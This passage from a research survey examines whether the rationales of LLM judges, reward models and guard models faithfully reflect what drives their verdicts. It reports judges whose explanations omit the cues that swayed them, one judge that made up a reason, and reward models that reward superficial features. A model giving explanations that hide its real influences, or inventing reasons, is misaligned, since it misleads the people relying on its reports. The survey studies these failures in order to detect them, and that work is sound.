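Here *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* responses. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance reached nearly 90% in 16 tries for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness.

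This is weak support, because any model that occasionally mentions the hint is more likely to mention it at least once if it gets more tries. A model that mentions it in 10% of its responses has an 81% chance of at least one mention in 16 responses, but someone who asks for an explanation normally reads only one. Extra tries hardly helped the small models with hints in metadata or visual marks, so the argument applies to only some cues. The experiment also took more samples instead of asking for longer ones, so it doesn't show whether the judges would have mentioned the labels if the prompt had asked for more than a brief reason.

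A second experiment gives better evidence. It took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present but that didn't mention it, and supplied this reasoning alongside the question without the hint:

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 10% with its original reasoning and 30% with the reasoning it wrote under the hint, the indirect effect is 20 percentage points, which must come entirely from the text of the reasoning. With the professor's hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore changed the answer partly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

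This defence can't work when the judge gives its verdict before its reasoning. Even when the reasoning comes first, a reader doesn't learn what influenced it.

Swapping the labels also gives evidence that a single rationale can't provide. Suppose a judge prefers answer A because it is "clearer" when A has the "new" label, then prefers answer B because it is "clearer" when B has the label. Clarity can't explain the change, because the texts stayed the same. It may still have played some part in each verdict, but neither rationale mentions the label, which was the only thing that differed.

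Labels can affect a rationale even if the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had LLM judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older programs that extract sentences from the source. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. In a further condition, they saw swapped labels and then the true ones. For cases where swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, the researchers measured how far the explanation had moved:

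drift = (1 − cos(*e*₁, *e*₂)) / 2

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are embeddings of the two explanations, and cos is their cosine similarity, so identical embeddings have a drift of 0. Tapwal and colleagues report that judges substantially adapted their explanations to the labels. But two explanations that give the same reason in different words also have some drift, so isolating the labels' effect requires comparing the reported drift with the drift between repeated explanations written without labels.

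They also had the judge write notes on each summary, with passages from the source, before stating a preference. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. This made its verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels.

### Newer judges and longer reasoning

The six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* date from 2024 and 2025, and each gave only a short reason. A judge that reasons at length has more room to mention a label but may still not mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with a similar model without that training. They found the same number of unmentioned biases in both models on loan applications.

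Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a different cue in *Context Over Content*, a statement of the consequences of the judge's verdicts. They asked three judges to label 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It labelled 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses unsafe when the prompt gave no consequences, and 23.3% when the prompt said that high-scoring models would go to millions of users. Most effects were smaller, and some went in the opposite direction.

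A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias. But the search may not have worked properly. The keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and at least one of these should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed results also cover only 3,460 of the judgements.

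*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can run code, query databases and search the web as they decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers ran each case three times without a cue and took the majority verdict, then ran it three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The repeated runs help separate the note's effect from ordinary variation. Where the original verdict was right, the false note overturned 287 of Claude Opus 4.7's 747 verdicts (38%) and 78 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 731 (11%).

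An expert's opinion is relevant evidence, so some deference is reasonable. But these judges could check the facts themselves, and often did before they deferred to the expert.

Brown and colleagues classified how the verdicts went wrong and did not count how often the rationales mentioned the note, but their published examples show that rationales vary widely. In one, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. In another, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted this in all three runs without the note but failed the answer in all three runs with the note, and the published rationale gave the missing link as a reason.

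A third judge found that an agent had sorted nine files correctly but still failed it. The judge's main reason, that the official check would look in a different folder, was made up. The judge also listed the expert's opinion as evidence, so a count of mentions would treat the rationale as acknowledging that opinion.

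## Tests that rewrite the responses a reward model has scored

Unlike an LLM judge, which users can ask for its reasons, a typical reward model outputs only a score. Researchers therefore rewrite the response it scored and look at how the score changes.

### How two scores become a preference

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have picked the better answer in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's scores, *r*, into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

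P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose a pancake recipe with quantities scores 2.3 and one without them scores 0.4. The difference is 1.9, so the formula gives an 87% probability that people prefer the first recipe. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If both recipes scored 100 points more, it would still be 87%, so a score of 2.3 means little by itself, and you can't tell from it what produced the score. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore explain comparisons instead of scores. They ask why one answer beat another and what would have reversed the result.

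### Rewriting along 15 attributes

Jiang and colleagues listed 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in an answer, then rewrites the answer around those words, making the winning answer worse or the losing answer better. This produces 30 rewrites per comparison, and the reward model scores them all.

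Jiang and colleagues call rewrites that flip the reward model's preference counterfactuals and the rest semifactuals. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead, while making it encourage cheating drops it below the other answer. Harmlessness therefore appears to affect this preference more than helpfulness does.

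Coverage is the share of comparisons for which the method finds at least one rewrite of a given kind. The researchers measured it on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The method found flips for both the winning and the losing answer in 69% of comparisons about harmful requests, 80% of those about helpfulness, and 33% of those in a dataset with much longer answers. Two methods that rewrote answers without a target attribute did so in at most 26%.

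High flip coverage doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a drastic enough rewrite will flip almost any preference. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the instruction to stay close to the relevant words, flip coverage on the helpfulness data stayed at 80%, but coverage of rewrites that didn't flip the preference fell from 74% to 13%. If every rewrite flips the preference, the results can't show which attribute matters.

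The prompt also makes it harder to link a flip to its attribute. GPT-4o has to improve the losing answer's clarity, for instance, but also make it a better response than the winner. The rewrite may then win because GPT-4o improved something else.

To describe a reward model as a whole, Jiang and colleagues pool the single cases into a preference flip rate for each attribute:

flip rate = comparisons flipped by rewriting that attribute / all comparisons

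They calculated it for three small reward models, one of which had been trained on the data about harmful requests. When they made winning answers in that data worse, this model's preferences depended the most distinctively of the three on harmlessness and on whether the answer avoided the question. The method therefore passed a rough known-answer test.

However, flip rates depend on how close the original scores were. A rewrite that lowers an answer's score by one point flips the preference if the answer led by half a point, but not if it led by two. The results also depend on which answer GPT-4o rewrites. For each model and dataset, the ranking of attributes from worsening the higher-scored answer correlated only weakly (0.03 to 0.49) with the ranking from improving the lower-scored one.

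The most convincing finding came from a much smaller edit. When asked to make a polite reply less appropriate, GPT-4o often turned "What do you mean?" into "What the hell do you mean?" Across 110 such pairs, the three small models preferred the rude version 51% to 75% of the time, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30% and 15% of the time. Because the edit adds so little, there are few other explanations for the change in score.

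### Rewriting twice

Most attributes are harder to change in isolation. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when told to change nothing but the target attribute. They propose rewriting each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For an answer that starts with the attribute,

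effect = *r*(rewritten to remove it, then to restore it) − *r*(rewritten to remove it)

GPT-4o has now tidied up both texts, so the effect of the tidying should cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite started with "It" again but had no errors, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

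Across the whole dataset, too, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further below zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

They also proved that double rewriting gives the correct average effect under two assumptions:

- The side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix errors when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
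- The side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the score. Fixing an error must be worth the same number of points whether or not the answer has the attribute.

The first assumption fails when rewriting in one direction also changes something that rewriting in the other direction doesn't. In one of the published examples, an answer lists potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables as "popular choices". When GPT-4o was asked to make the answer negative, it called them "unpopular choices", and the score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. When asked to make it positive again, it called them exciting options, and the score rose to 0.107. Only the negative version says the vegetables are unpopular, which is probably false, so double rewriting can't separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy here.

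The guarantee also covers only averages, much like the causal concept effects that CEBaB measures. In a single case, the side effects of the two rewrites may differ by chance. The method is therefore better suited to questions about a reward model's general tendencies, such as whether it favours long answers. Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing the scores of long and short answers greatly overstated the effect of length in the reward models they tested. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from other differences between long and short answers.

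### RewardExplainer

Both of these methods need someone to choose the attributes, and they need new rewrites for every case. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to read a prompt and two scored answers and write its own reasons for the reward model's preference. A reason might be "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". The training had four steps:

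1. GPT-4o wrote reasons for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learned to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposed several reasons for each of 4,000 other pairs.
3. Another language model tested each reason with two edits. It added the behaviour to the losing answer, which should raise the score, and removed it from the winning answer, which should lower the score.
4. The explainer then trained on the outcomes. It learned to prefer reasons that had passed both tests over reasons that hadn't.

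He and colleagues trained explainers for three reward models, using three different language models as the starting point. They evaluated each explainer on 300 new pairs, with three reasons per pair. These are the results for the smallest explainer, which has 4 billion parameters. "Both" is the percentage of reasons that passed both tests, and "prediction" is the percentage that let a judge model identify the winning answer:

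| Source of the reasons | FsfairX: both | FsfairX: prediction | Skywork: both | Skywork: prediction | RM-Mistral: both | RM-Mistral: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 21 | 74 | 23 | 72 | 19 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 75 | 35 | 79 | 38 | 77 |
| Explainer after step 1 | 32 | 74 | 27 | 61 | 38 | 78 |
| Explainer after step 4 | **48** | **92** | **41** | **86** | **43** | **87** |

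Training on the outcomes helped in every case, and repeating the training with different random seeds on RM-Mistral changed the results very little. But across all three reward models and all three sizes of explainer, only 38% to 48% of the reasons passed both tests, so a reader should not assume that an untested reason is right.

The comparison with the contrastive method is not entirely fair. For each pair, He and colleagues had GPT-4o pick three attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list, then tested those attributes as if they were finished explanations. In the original method, the rewrites are the explanation, so a user sees which attributes changed the preference and which didn't. The 21% therefore measures how well GPT-4o picks relevant attributes from a fixed list of broad terms.

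### What the two tests require

A reason passes if the score moves in the right direction by any amount. For one pair of answers, which sorted animals into predators and prey, RM-Mistral gave the winner 5.125 and the loser 1.445. One of the explainer's reasons was that the winner explained ambiguous categories. Adding such explanations to the loser raised its score by 0.297, and removing them from the winner lowered its score by 1.000, so the reason passed. But the rise closed only 8% of the gap. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it lowered the probability of preferring the winner from 97.5% to 96.7%. The reason may well account for a small part of the preference, but it doesn't explain why the answer won. Jiang and colleagues use a much stricter test, which requires the preference to flip.

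Because the threshold is so low, we need to know how often an unrelated edit would pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, half would pass each test and a quarter would pass both. Unrelated edits do move scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the wording or format of answers without changing their meaning or which one was better. In one test, it swapped the formats that correct and incorrect mathematical answers used for their final result, and a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

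An unrelated edit might pass both tests more than a quarter of the time, because one test checks whether the edit raises the lower score and the other checks whether it lowers the higher score. Part of the gap between two answers' scores may come from quirks of wording that happen to score well. An edit that disturbs those quirks will tend to raise the low score and lower the high one, whatever the reason for the edit. He and colleagues made random edits, but only to compare their quality with that of the targeted ones, and they don't report how often the random edits would have passed.

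The contrastive method's results seem to contradict this, since only 27% of its attributes passed the adding test on FsfairX, far below half. Many reasons probably failed before any answer was edited, because the procedure first discards any reason that doesn't describe something clearly stronger in the winning answer. The best explainer's pass rates of 65.33% for adding and 48.44% for both equal 588 and 436 out of all 900 reasons, so discarded reasons apparently counted as failures. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from describing the visible differences between answers more accurately, without any improvement in identifying which differences affect the score.

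The prediction test has a similar weakness. The judge model is given one reason and both answers, and picks the answer that fits the reason better. But the explainer was shown which answer had won before it wrote the reason. If only the winner mentioned earthquakes, the reason "mentions earthquakes" would identify it, even if mentioning them had no effect on the reward model's score. The rise from 74% to 92% therefore shows that the reasons distinguish the two answers better, but not that they could predict the reward model's choice between answers it hasn't yet scored.

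### Whether the edits change only one thing

RewardExplainer's editing prompts tell the model not to fix mistakes or improve the answer in other ways. Two language models rated a sample of the edits on how well they changed the target behaviour and left the rest alone, giving average ratings above 9 out of 10. Yet some of the published examples clearly change more than one thing.

One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The test checks whether the winning answer scored higher because it responds directly before giving context. The losing answer is confusing: it says that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but can't naturally do so. The edit puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the losing answer, and its score rises from 0.297 to 3.031. The edit makes the answer more direct but also much clearer about the facts, and either change could have raised the score.

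In another example, the prompt is why waves are always on land. The reason given for preferring the winning answer is that it includes an invitation to specify the type of wave. The edit to the losing answer replaces an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a question about which waves the user means. This raises the score by 2.468, though deleting the irrelevant question may account for some of the increase. The edit to the winning answer is a much cleaner test because it deletes only the closing invitation, and it lowers the score by just 0.313.

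He and colleagues compare each edited answer with the original, so the side effects of editing don't cancel as they do in double rewriting. They could make them cancel by removing the added behaviour again and comparing the two edited versions. Another safeguard is to use several rewriters. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had an AI system propose undesirable preferences of a leading reward model, then tested them with rewrites by models from three companies. A preference counted only if it was statistically significant on prompts the system hadn't used in its search, and if an LLM judge disfavoured the same feature. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 passed. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions.

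That standard suits general claims because it averages over many answers. For a single judgement, a tester could have several models make the same edit and accept the reason only if the score moved in the expected direction each time.

### Training on the signal that grades the explainer

The explainer was trained on the outcomes of the same kind of test that later graded it. This is partly a strength, because a reward model's responses to edits are evidence of what it rewards, and an explainer that learns from them should explain new cases better. For the evaluation, He and colleagues also used new pairs of answers and a different language model to make the edits, so the explainer couldn't succeed by memorising reasons or exploiting patterns in one model's edits.

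But the explainer may also have learned which kinds of reason tend to pass. "Provides additional context" gives a rewriter much more freedom to improve a poor answer than "uses bullet points" does. An explainer rewarded for passing could learn to favour reasons like the first, even where the bullet points had more influence on the original score. Any flaw in the test, such as edits that also correct mistakes, would then affect both the explainer's training and its grade.

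He and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate whether the reasons described real differences between the answers, at the right level of detail and in the right direction. On FsfairX, training on the outcomes raised the smallest explainer's average rating from 1.33 to 1.65 out of 2. This is evidence that training didn't make the reasons vaguer, but the judge didn't see the scores, so it could only assess how well the reasons described the text.

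A stronger check would test whether the explainer identifies a preference planted in a reward model. Wang and colleagues tested how many planted biases their own search could find.

Even so, some of RewardExplainer's reasons are informative. In one example, the task was to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which gives *v* = −1. RM-Mistral scored an answer that worked through the steps and reached 24 higher than one that just stated 4. RewardExplainer's first reason for this preference was the step-by-step explanation. Adding steps to the losing answer raised its score by 1.312, and removing them from the winning answer lowered its score by 3.586. Both answers are wrong, so the reward model seems to have rewarded the appearance of careful working.

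### Using the reasons to correct a reward model

He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for biases. They took 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and, where the model disagreed with people, kept the reasons that passed both tests. Another language model merged these reasons into a short list. For RM-Mistral, the list had six biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

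They then tried to train the biases away. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers that people had rejected so that each showed one of the biases, for example by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". They checked that the answer people had chosen was still better, then trained each reward model to prefer it. Half of the training pairs were targeted in this way and half were general. For comparison, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same number of general pairs alone.

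RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a model, and JudgeBench tests its general ability to judge answers:

| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | General | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted and general | **77.8** | **70.4** | **60.3** |
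| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | **63.5** |
| RM-Mistral | General | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted and general | **78.7** | **74.5** | 62.2 |
| Skywork | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork | General | 77.6 | 76.4 | **71.5** |
| Skywork | Targeted and general | **78.0** | **76.6** | 70.3 |

General training alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three models. The targeted pairs added 4 to 5 points on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but almost nothing for Skywork, which started from a higher score.

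These gains are only indirect evidence that the explanations were right. Padding and assertive wording are well-known weaknesses of reward models, and training against them might have helped even if RewardExplainer had not identified them. A further comparison, with training against biases from a standard list, would show how much the explanations contributed.

Better benchmark scores also can't establish that a bias is gone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can replace it with another. They used a reward model to train a small chatbot and subtracted points for length. The chatbot's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

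Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model will write new answers, which may exploit weaknesses in the reward model that the collection doesn't reveal. Their own results all come from such collections. To find out whether their correction worked, they would have to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or use that reward model to pick the best of many answers, and then check the chatbot's answers or the selected ones for changes in accuracy, length, confidence and flattery.

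## Describing an evaluator's overall behaviour and testing the description

Combining explanations of many individual judgements might help a developer predict how an automated evaluator will treat new cases, which a single explanation can't do. Jiang and colleagues combined their explanations by counting how often rewriting an answer to change each attribute flipped a reward model's preference. To find patterns in the reasons that RewardExplainer gives for many pairs of answers, He and colleagues converted the reasons into embeddings and grouped the similar ones. One pattern they found was a preference for answers that end by restating their main point.

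In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM turn explanations of single decisions into rules that can classify new prompts. They use one algorithm, CLoVE, to explain the decisions and another, GloVE, to combine the explanations.

### CLoVE: explaining one decision

In the paper's main example, someone asks how to cut off the heads of some fish they are cooking, and a guard model wrongly labels the question harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in four steps:

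1. A separate language model argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the guard model towards each label. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another language model checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE discards the concepts that fail.
4. The remaining concepts form a rule: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

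The DESPITE part is useful to a developer because it suggests how to narrow the guard model's criteria, in this case by exempting cooking.

Many guard models can output only a label, so CLoVE needs a separate model to guess the candidate reasons in the first step.

Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but their published algorithm never changes a concept and runs the guard model again. LIME tests words by removing them, so the words have some causal basis, but CLoVE only asks a language model whether those words support the concept. That check can be lenient. "Fish" and "cooking" clearly support "culinary context", but it is hard to see how they support "genuine inquiry". A direct test would reword the question to ask about "preparing" the fish and check whether the label changed.

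### GloVE: merging explanations into rules

GloVE starts by drawing all the local explanations as one graph. Each concept is a point, and an arrow runs from every concept that supported a decision to every concept that counted against it. The fish prompt contributes four arrows, from each of its two harmful concepts to each of its two harmless ones. GloVE then shrinks the graph by repeating these steps:

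1. Pick a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label, such as "cutting off heads", "stabbing" and "strangling".
2. Have a language model suggest several names for the cluster, such as "violent act".
3. Use a program called FactReasoner to estimate the probability that each concept implies each name, and choose the name that the most concepts imply.
4. Merge those concepts into one point with the new name, and attach their arrows to it.

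Each point left at the end becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF violent act DESPITE cooking".

Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the arrows between concepts, and that the final concepts follow from the original ones with at least a minimum probability. This minimum shrinks with every round. If FactReasoner's threshold is 0.9, five rounds multiply the minimum by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The proofs relate the rules only to CLoVE's explanations, so if CLoVE misidentified the guard model's reasons, GloVE's summary will repeat the mistake.

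Oddly, a rule with a DESPITE part applies to a new prompt only if the prompt contains the main concept and at least one of the opposing concepts. "Harmful IF violent act DESPITE cooking" therefore covers the fish question but not a plain request for help with a stabbing, which needs a different rule.

### How well the rules match two guard models

Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on seven datasets of harmful and harmless text, using the decisions of two guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that finds locally important words and builds a decision tree from them. Their main score, fidelity, is the share of prompts where the rules give the same decision as the guard model.

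High fidelity is easy to get if a guard model nearly always gives the same label. A useful comparison is a rule that labels every prompt harmful, whose fidelity equals the share of prompts that the guard model labels harmful. The paper doesn't give this share, but its other scores limit what it can be. Let *A* be the fidelity and *H* the share of prompts that both the rules and the guard model label harmful. The F1 score is then

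F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + 1 − *A*), so *H* = F1 × (1 − *A*) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share of prompts that a guard model labels harmful must lie between *H* and *H* + (1 − *A*), where *H* is the share that both the model and the description of it label harmful, and *A* is the description's fidelity, the share of prompts on which the two agree. For LlamaGuard on the XSTest dataset, GloVE's fidelity of 0.60 and F1 of 0.66 give a lower bound of 0.39. GELPE's fidelity of 0.63 and F1 of 0.08 give an upper bound of 0.39. LlamaGuard therefore labelled about 39% of the prompts harmful.

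The table shows the fidelity of each method, with the estimated fidelity of the all-harmful rule. The ranges allow for rounding and assume that both methods faced the same prompts:

| Dataset | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | Granite: all harmful | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE | LlamaGuard: all harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | about 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
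| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.31–0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | about 0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 | – |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.57 | 0.68 | – |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | about 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | – |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 | about 0.39 |

The estimates for AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests come from a version of GloVE without FactReasoner. Its rules and Granite Guardian never both labelled a prompt harmful, and the rules' fidelity was 0.05 on AgentHarm and 0 on SimpleSafetyTests. Most likely, the rules labelled every prompt harmless while Granite Guardian labelled 95% of the AgentHarm prompts and 100% of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts harmful. Dashes mark cases where the published scores contradict each other or leave the share too uncertain to estimate.

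GloVE's highest scores are therefore its least informative. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so the rule that labels everything harmful matches the guard model whenever the guard model flags a request. If Granite Guardian flags 98% of them, that rule also scores 0.98. The rule probably scores higher than GloVE on AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests.

The strongest evidence for GloVE comes from Granite Guardian's decisions on OpenAIMod and SafeRLHF, where GloVE scored 0.83 and 0.84. Giving every prompt the same label would score well below that on both. But on LlamaGuard's XSTest decisions, labelling every prompt harmless would score about 0.61, slightly more than GloVE's 0.60.

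### Why matching decisions doesn't show matching reasons

Even fidelity well above that of these simple rules does not establish why the guard model blocks a prompt. Suppose one guard model blocks any prompt with a violent verb, and another blocks requests for help with violence. If every violent verb in a dataset appears in a harmful request, the rule "harmful IF violent act" will match both models perfectly. Only prompts like the fish question can distinguish them. XSTest contains many safe prompts that look dangerous, which may be why GloVE's scores fell there.

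To apply a rule, a person or another model must also decide whether a new prompt contains a concept such as "distressing imagery". A language model could base this decision on its own criteria for harm. A vague rule could then match the guard model's judgements because both models recognise harm, even if they do so in different ways.

Another of Gajcin and colleagues' experiments shows that a description can stop matching the model it describes when the inputs change. They had a language model add unrelated text before and after 100 OpenAIMod prompts. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues present this as a strength of the rules, which it would be if the rules were meant to replace the guard model. But a faithful description should fail where the guard model fails. If the two started out about equally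 accurate, as they were on the full dataset, they must have disagreed on about a third of the altered prompts. Someone relying on the rules would have had no warning of this weakness. Separately, Gajcin and colleagues ran a small user study to test whether the rules help people predict the guard model's decisions.

### Weighing concepts with regression

GloVE's rules don't say how much each concept matters. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, estimate this with a regression. They explained 12 sources of preferences: people, two reward models, and nine LLM judges, some of which were the same language model with different prompts. The preferences covered eight domains, including food recipes and safety. The method has four steps:

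1. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads batches of answer pairs and proposes concepts that might explain why one answer won. The researchers merge duplicates, and treat a concept as shared if it turns up in at least half of the domains.
2. For each pair, Gemini decides which answer shows more of each relevant concept. The concept gets 1 if it is the first answer, −1 if it is the second and 0 if they are equal. In another version, Gemini scores each answer from 1 to 7 and the concept gets the difference.
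3. A logistic regression learns to predict the preferences from these numbers.
4. The regression's weights serve as the explanation.

The weight of each concept has two parts, because a concept such as concealing information may matter a great deal in answers about safety but hardly at all in recipes. In domain *d*, the weights are

β(*d*) = *b* + *s*(*d*)

where *b* is the same everywhere and *s*(*d*) is the adjustment for that domain. The predicted probability that the first answer wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*d*) · *x*)), where *x* lists the concept values. Training penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short. It also rewards *b* for predicting well without the adjustments, so that the explanation can extend to new domains.

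Calderon and colleagues make the weights easier to read by converting them into a lift, the percentage by which the predicted probability rises when a concept's value increases by one. For a global explanation, the lift is roughly 50 times the weight. Suppose clarity has a shared weight of 0.4 and an adjustment of 0.2 for recipes. Its lift for recipes is about 50 × 0.6 = 30%. Computed exactly, the probability would rise from 50% to about 65% if the two answers were otherwise evenly matched. A local explanation uses the actual pair, so if the first answer already had a 90% chance of winning, the same increase in clarity would raise that chance by only about 5%, to 94%.

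The regression predicted preferences about as well as less transparent methods, or better. But its weights show only which concepts correlate with winning. If clear answers in the data also tend to be correct, and no concept captures correctness, the weight on clarity will reflect the effects of both.

Calderon and colleagues therefore also told language models to write new answers that showed the concepts with the most weight for a particular judge. The judge consistently preferred these answers to others. This is better evidence than prediction alone, because the concepts came from old answers and the test used new ones. But the test changes several concepts at once, and a model told to be clear and thorough may improve other things too, so the result supports the list as a whole more than the weight of any one concept.

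They also used the explanations to settle ties, where an LLM judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. This happened in 10% to 30% of cases. Asking the judge again, with the concepts that mattered most to people, raised its agreement with people by up to 10%. This shows that the explanation of human preferences was useful, but it doesn't test the explanation of the judge.

### Readable concepts and accurate predictions

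Readable concepts may capture only part of what determines a judge's preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected the preferences of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. They converted the texts to embeddings and used several methods to extract 32 features from each set, without choosing any concepts in advance.

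A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers checked the description on 100 further pairs. They measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair where the judge chose the first answer above a random pair where it chose the second.

The most readable method applied a sparse autoencoder (a small network that represents each input with only a few active features) to the differences between the answers' embeddings. It produced 18 features with reliable descriptions, but its AUC was only 0.61 to 0.66. Methods that first trained a network to predict the judge's choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their features had reliable descriptions. The 18 descriptions therefore capture some real tendencies of these judges but miss much of what determines their choices.

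All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more wary than the site's users of advice to file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment. Like Calderon and colleagues' weights, these tendencies are associations, so some other feature of the answers could explain them.

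A description can also be too general, even if it predicts an evaluator's judgements accurately. *PReMISE* (2026) examines rubrics, which are lists of criteria meant to explain a set of preferences. It argues that a good rubric should apply to most of the prompts it covers, apply less to unrelated prompts, and measure more than one thing. Rubrics from two existing methods applied more often to unrelated prompts than to the prompts they came from, by 5.9 and 4.6 percentage points. A criterion such as "the answer is helpful" could fit almost any evaluator, so it provides little information about a particular one.

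### Shortcuts in preference data

Another approach looks for patterns in the data used to train or test evaluators. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns, such as "the answer has more than 300 words". Each pattern is written as a line of code that returns true or false, so a computer can check it on every example without needing a model to judge whether a concept is present.

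UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It measures the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, UNMASK then has GPT-4o remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and records how the trained model's output changes.

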